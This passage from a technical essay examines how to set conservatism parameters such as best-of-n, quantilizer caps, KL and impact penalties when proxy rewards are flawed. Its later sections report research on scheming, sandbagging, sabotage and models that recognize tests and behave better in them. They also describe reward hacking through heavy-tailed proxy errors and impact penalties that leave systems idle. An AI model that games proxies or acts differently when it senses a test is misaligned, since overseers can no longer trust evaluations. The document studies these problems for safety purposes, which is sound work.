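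A linear loss is also a poor model when overshooting by any amount causes a disaster. Suppose the disaster loses 100 units and each forgone draw still loses 1. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 then gains at most 1 unit. Under the middle belief, it has about a 4.4% chance of crossing the threshold, an expected loss of 4.4 units, so the designer should stay at the base policy. The right setting in this case depends on the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, and no fixed percentile gives it.

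Overshooting is also not always worse than undershooting. In the earlier example where true value is u − u²⁰, n = 2 and n = 10 do equally well, one on each side of the peak. Missing the peak by a given factor loses the same amount of value in either direction, so the designer there has no reason to lean towards caution. To claim that overshooting is worse, the designer needs a reason to think that the worst outputs do real damage instead of merely being useless.

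### The tail of the belief is an estimate of harm

An objector can accept all of this and still ask where the designer's belief came from. When the costs are strongly unequal, the choice of setting depends almost entirely on the lower tail of that belief, which is where the designer knows least.

Two beliefs about T can share a median of 100 and a 50% chance that T lies between 51 and 196, yet lead to very different settings. Suppose one is lognormal, and in the other the logarithm of T follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. At 9 to 1 they give similar settings, 28 and 24, but at 99 to 1 they give 9.8 and 1.8. A designer would have trouble saying which belief they held, and thresholds from a few similar systems wouldn't distinguish the two, because the beliefs differ mainly in cases that come up once in a hundred.

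A dam builder faces the same difficulty but usually has decades of river levels to work from. The nearest equivalent for a new AI system is a record of where earlier systems went wrong, which people compiled by evaluating harm. So although the rule removes the need for an evaluator of this system's outputs, the belief it requires still depends on what earlier evaluators found.

This only partly defends step 5. A believable lower percentile for T is a much weaker requirement than an evaluator fit to optimize against, and a designer who has that percentile isn't choosing arbitrarily. A designer with no relevant experience could still write down a distribution, but its tail would be a guess, and so would the setting at 99 to 1.

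### Using a bound instead of a distribution

A designer who doesn't trust the tail of the distribution can instead set a bound on how wrong the proxy could be and plan for the worst case within it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns this approach into a rule for when to stop training.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the proxy's error is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward. Suppose the designer believes this angle is at most θ. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy is at most φ + θ from the true direction, so it is certain to increase the true reward if φ + θ is less than 90°. Training should therefore stop once a step gains proxy reward at less than sin θ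 times the fastest possible rate. For θ = 30° that threshold is half the fastest rate, and for θ = 60° it is 87%, which allows very little deviation from the proxy's direction.

Setting θ too low can do more harm than setting it too high, and the reply depends on this difference. A θ that is too high stops training too early and loses some reward, while one that is too low may produce a policy as bad as one trained with no safeguard.

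Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as grids and random decision problems with up to 512 states. It prevented the fall in true reward in every case, but it lost more reward than they had expected. The average loss was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the problem, though it was smaller when θ was small. Unrestrained optimization had caused a fall in only 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward or leave it unchanged.

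They conclude that the method suits cases where avoiding the fall is essential. They suggest estimating θ from, among other things, the amount of training data behind the proxy and, where it is available, expert judgment of the true reward. Using expert judgment requires an evaluator again, though one who has to produce only a single number.

### When the cautious setting is the dangerous one

The discussion so far assumes that the most cautious settings are safe and only make the system less useful. Whether that is true depends on what the system does when it isn't optimizing.

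In the robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the base policy broke a safety constraint in 10.3% of episodes. With 75 candidates, the rate was 4.5% with an accurate verifier and averaged 9.1% with flawed ones. The base policy, which is the most cautious setting, was thus less safe than the boldest setting, even with a flawed proxy. One reason is that half of the verifier's weight was on predicted safety, so stronger selection also selected more strongly against harm. For a system like this, c_under includes injuries as well as lost usefulness, so the case for a low n is much weaker.

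The average also combines very different results. On a group of tasks near simulated human hands, one kind of verifier error cut safe completions from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. On a soda-handover task, another kind cut them from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The study picked out these cases, among others, because the effect was strong, and the soda figures come from ten episodes per setting. But they suggest that the threshold can vary several-fold between tasks for the same robot, so a designer who uses one n for all tasks should assign probability to a wide range of thresholds.

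The most cautious setting of an impact penalty keeps the system at its baseline, which usually means doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is fine for a cleaning robot but would probably crash a car on a highway. Measuring impact against inaction from the start, instead of from the present moment, doesn't necessarily help, because the system may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

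With such a baseline, a larger impact weight λ pulls the car towards the crash. Too much caution and too little can both kill someone, so the ratio of their costs may be close to 1, in which case the rule selects a setting near the middle of the designer's belief distribution over λ. If the safe range is narrow, the designer has to locate it, which the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lindner and colleagues also describe a vase on a conveyor belt. The system earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact, and the system can avoid that impact by putting the vase back after collecting its reward. Suppose the effort of putting it back reduces the reward by 0.2 and an intact vase counts as one unit of impact. The vase then survives if λ is below 0.2 and breaks if λ is above it.

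The obvious fix is to choose a better baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing one takes a lot of time and isn't always possible. They regard the problem as open for tasks that need continuous control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a related idea from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, who measures performance against a system that always delegates to a human. Handing the car back to an attentive driver is much safer than letting go of the wheel. Delegation fails when the driver is asleep, or when the system is used because no human can do the job.

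### How caution adds up

Even where doing nothing is safe, a system can easily become so cautious that it does nothing. Naiff and Goel note that too high an impact weight has this effect. They also suggest that when people disagree about an act's impact, it should count as impactful if any of them considers it so. This is sensible for two people, but if each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rating a harmless act as impactful, the rule blocks about 63% of harmless acts.

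More capable systems may make the problem worse. In a world where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, a system that foresees those effects in detail would rate almost every action as high-impact. Lindner and colleagues expect such a system to stay idle except at small values of λ, which may be too small to prevent real harm. They advise against limiting the system's ability to predict, since it needs that ability to avoid side effects.

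Loosening from a cautious start can recover some of the lost usefulness where a buffer exists, but each developer decides how much loss to tolerate, and competition affects that decision. Suppose a developer using the middle belief starts at 9 to 1, then finds that each forgone draw costs three times as much because customers leave for a bolder rival. The ratio falls to 3 to 1, the best n rises from 2.8 to 5.1, and the accepted chance of overshooting rises from 10% to 25%, although the system is no safer. The same shift occurs if the developer expects to pay for only a third of the damage, with others bearing the rest. The rule gives the best setting for whoever's costs go into it, so a developer's own costs can justify a much bolder setting than the public's would.

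## Harms that are missing from the calibration data

A designer who uses costs and beliefs to choose a cautious parameter value still relies on a record of past harms, which may not include the worst harm. Some harms are too rare to appear in it. If one output in a million is disastrous, a designer who labels 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of seeing a disaster. Others take too long to appear, such as the damage from bad pension advice, which comes decades after calibration. An evaluator may also mistake a harmful output for a harmless one. And a system may do harm only in real use, because the situations there differ from the tests or because it recognizes the tests and behaves differently in them.

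Labelling more outputs helps only with rare harms. Detecting delayed harms takes time, and detecting hidden harms requires a better evaluator, whose errors on those harms are hard to measure. Detecting harms that occur only in real use requires more realistic tests.

According to step 4 of the circularity objection, the conservatism parameter is redundant because a designer with a good evaluator can optimize against harm directly. Nobody can do that for a harm that no evaluator has scored, so the parameter is not redundant for missing harms. But missing harms make it much harder to answer step 5, which holds that the parameter's value is arbitrary, because the labelled data look the same whether or not those harms exist.

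In the earlier toy example, where one answer in 1,000 is worthless and outscores the rest, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no worthless answers. True value then seems to rise steadily with n, and HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, recommends the largest n available instead of 31.

Gui and colleagues prove that if an unseen flaw of this kind affects only the top fraction δ of outputs by proxy score, it changes the average true value of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of possible true values. A flaw in the top one in 100,000 can lower the average for best-of-10 by at most 0.01% of that range, though it could lower the average for best-of-100,000 by more than half of the range. If the range includes a disaster as bad as a million ordinary failures, losing 0.01% of the range is still as bad as 100 ordinary failures per output.

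They advise designers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of labelled answers per question. In one of their simulations, where errors were only slightly heavy-tailed, true value was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies it eventually falls.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The usual protection against unseen harms is to keep the policy close to a base policy that people already trust, and most developers measure closeness by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the base policy by this measure and still earn an enormous proxy score with no more true value than the base policy.

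Suppose the proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, or

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

When such errors make U heavy-tailed too, the proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs all score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average, however high t is. The KL cost is roughly

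$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, so its average score is 1.5. The table shows three ways to raise that average, with KL divergence in nats (natural-log units).

| Outputs scoring above | Base chance | Raised to | KL cost (nats) | New average score |
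|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0128 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0031 | 151.5 |

Making a one-in-a-billion event happen once in a thousand outputs requires a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats and doubles the average score. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

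Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence can move the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If true value is light-tailed, it stays near the base policy's level while the proxy score grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a policy that does no worse than the base policy. The result is more worrying when true value has a heavy lower tail, meaning that rare disasters do enormous damage. If a one-in-a-billion event does a million units of damage, raising its probability to one in a thousand raises the expected damage per output from 0.001 units to 1,000.

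The conclusion reverses if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by

$$e^{U/\kappa} = e^{V/\kappa}\,e^{X/\kappa},$$

up to a constant. Under independence, the second factor doesn't affect how true values are distributed. The policy therefore gains as much true value as if developers had trained it on V itself, and if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as κ shrinks.

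Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, and show that a natural weaker assumption isn't enough. In their example, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to outputs in that middle range, and average true value levels off at 1 however hard the system optimizes. (They give the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.) They suspect that some dependence between error and value explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall.

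### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

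Samples of this size reveal little about outputs that the base policy produces once in a billion, so they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points. A quantilizer with the same divergence could pick from the top one in 630,000 outputs, which would gain far more.

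This is decent evidence that those two models are light-tailed. It isn't conclusive, since no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error.

Even with heavy tails, training may not find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty, the proxy score and KL divergence both grow. They expect worse results when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hit a target. A policy at the cap can make its rare exploits more extreme only by giving up quality or exploiting the flaw less often, and giving up quality lowers the proxy score less.

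A bounded reward prevents the problem but may introduce another. If developers clip the rewards of a system that trades shares, the system has no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

Later work has also mostly found light tails, at least on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, had to create heavy tails artificially by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. The transformation doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so it wouldn't affect best-of-n or a quantilizer. But it made training with a KL penalty unstable, and a stronger reward model's scores no longer rose steadily with the proxy's.

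Designers can't easily check the tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it from the top few scores among the candidate answers to each prompt, but so few scores give a noisy estimate. The shape of the scores may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the labelled data of Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top scores did no better than guessing at predicting where a cap on n would help.

### Caps that don't average

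KL divergence can stay small even when a rare event becomes much more likely, because it is an average over outputs, whereas a likelihood-ratio bound applies to every output separately. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises that chance to at most one in ten million.

Yet this quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy, about 360 times that of the policy that makes the event happen once in 1,000 outputs. A small KL divergence is therefore not good evidence of safety against rare harms.

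Zhang and colleagues study a family of measures that covers the ground between the two. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α grows. At order 2, it is a rescaled version of the χ² divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The table shows how common a one-in-a-billion event can become under a limit of 4.6 nats on each measure.

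| Limit of 4.6 nats on | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 in 4 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Log of the largest likelihood ratio | 1 in 10 million |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit of any order above 1 also bounds the rise in proxy score for a broad class of heavy tails, which excludes power laws such as 1/t³. In their experiments, higher orders did better than KL both with the artificial tails and in attacks that pushed a reward model to extreme scores. But the theorem bounds only the proxy score, and the table shows that order 2 still leaves a lot of room for a rare disaster.

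The quantilizer's bound requires the base policy's harm rate to be one in a billion. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about three billion harmless outputs, so designers have to assume it. The bound still requires the cap to cover whole plans and the harm to be one-sided. The harm rate must also hold in the situations where people will use the system, which may differ from those where it was measured.

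### Models that recognize tests

A harm rate measured in tests can be too low because the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint project with OpenAI on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written policy against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But both organisations caution that the models were also getting better at recognizing tests, which may explain part of the fall.

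Some direct evidence supports this worry. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that models' explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them.

Newer measurements suggest that models recognize tests fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Small changes in method matter, since which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

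*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

Li and colleagues measured whether models recognize tests, but not whether this recognition changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of models in Indian languages, cites one team that found a gap of more than 1% in how often models complied with requests in only five of 25 models. Another team found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

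How much this distorts a calibration depends on whether the model recognizes tests more often at some settings than at others. If a model does no harm on tests it recognizes, and it recognizes the same share of tests at every setting, the measured harm rates are all too low but in the right order. A designer with an absolute limit on harm would still choose too bold a setting.

Tests can also rank settings in the wrong order, because models may recognize tests more often as training proceeds. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it recognized a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Suppose a model with a cautious setting does harm in 2% of real cases and recognizes 20% of tests, while with a bolder setting it does harm in 5% of real cases and recognizes 80% of tests. If it does no harm in the tests it recognizes, the measured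 harm rates would be 1.6% and 1.0%, so the bolder setting would look safer.

Test recognition is a bigger problem for the KL coefficient than for best-of-n or a quantilizer. The KL coefficient acts during training, so a policy can stay close to the base policy on test prompts and move far from it on others. Best-of-n and quantilizers select from the base policy's outputs at the time of use, so their caps hold for every request, whether or not the model recognizes a test. But these caps only limit harm to a multiple of the base policy's harm rate. If the base policy does no harm on tests it recognizes, and recognizes 80% of them, its real harm rate is five times the measured one, and the quantilizer's bound is five times too low.

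### What can stand in for evaluation

When nobody can observe the harm, a designer can rely on the base policy's record, assuming that the base policy rarely does the harm and that future situations will resemble past ones. These assumptions can be well supported when the base policy is human and the harm is a visible catastrophe. If people have made ten billion decisions of some kind without a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is below about three in ten billion with 95% confidence.

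With q = 0.01, the bound becomes three in 100 million decisions. A system that makes a million decisions a day could then cause about 11 catastrophes a year without exceeding the bound. The actual number could well be zero, but the guarantee is useless at that volume. A clean record is also weak evidence about delayed harms, because the damage from past decisions may not have appeared yet.

Another response is to set a limit that holds for any kind of harm. The clearest case is a likelihood-ratio bound, which assumes that the base policy's expected harm is small, including from harms nobody has thought of. The χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes less, because it needs only a positive correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Their definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

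A missing harm can still distort the estimate of that correlation. Suppose a sample gives a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 for the true reward, but misses a one-in-a-billion disaster that lowers the true reward by a million units. The real correlation is then about 0.025. But the formula's weight rises only from 0.60σ to just under σ, so a designer who had used σ from the start would still be guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy. The guarantee fails if the disaster is so severe, or its proxy score so high, that the correlation becomes negative.

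Designers can also calibrate on a stand-in, an observable harm that they expect to behave like the missing one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* uses 26 tests for behaviours such as lying, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which might appear before full scheming does. This approach assumes that the missing harm becomes common at the same setting as the stand-in, or at a bolder one. If lying becomes common at n = 50 but undetectable sabotage becomes common at n = 10, a designer who stops at n = 40 because lying is still rare has chosen a setting where sabotage is already common.

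Of these responses, only stand-ins let a designer compare settings by experiment, but their results can mislead if models recognize the tests. Stand-ins also lose much of their value if developers train against them. A model trained not to lie in tests may still sabotage at settings where it no longer lies.

A designer can partly check whether known harms are good stand-ins for missing ones by leaving one known harm out, choosing a setting from the rest, and measuring how often the omitted harm occurs at that setting. If it is also rare, the stand-ins are more credible. But this check works only for harms that people can already detect, and the missing ones may be missing because they behave differently.
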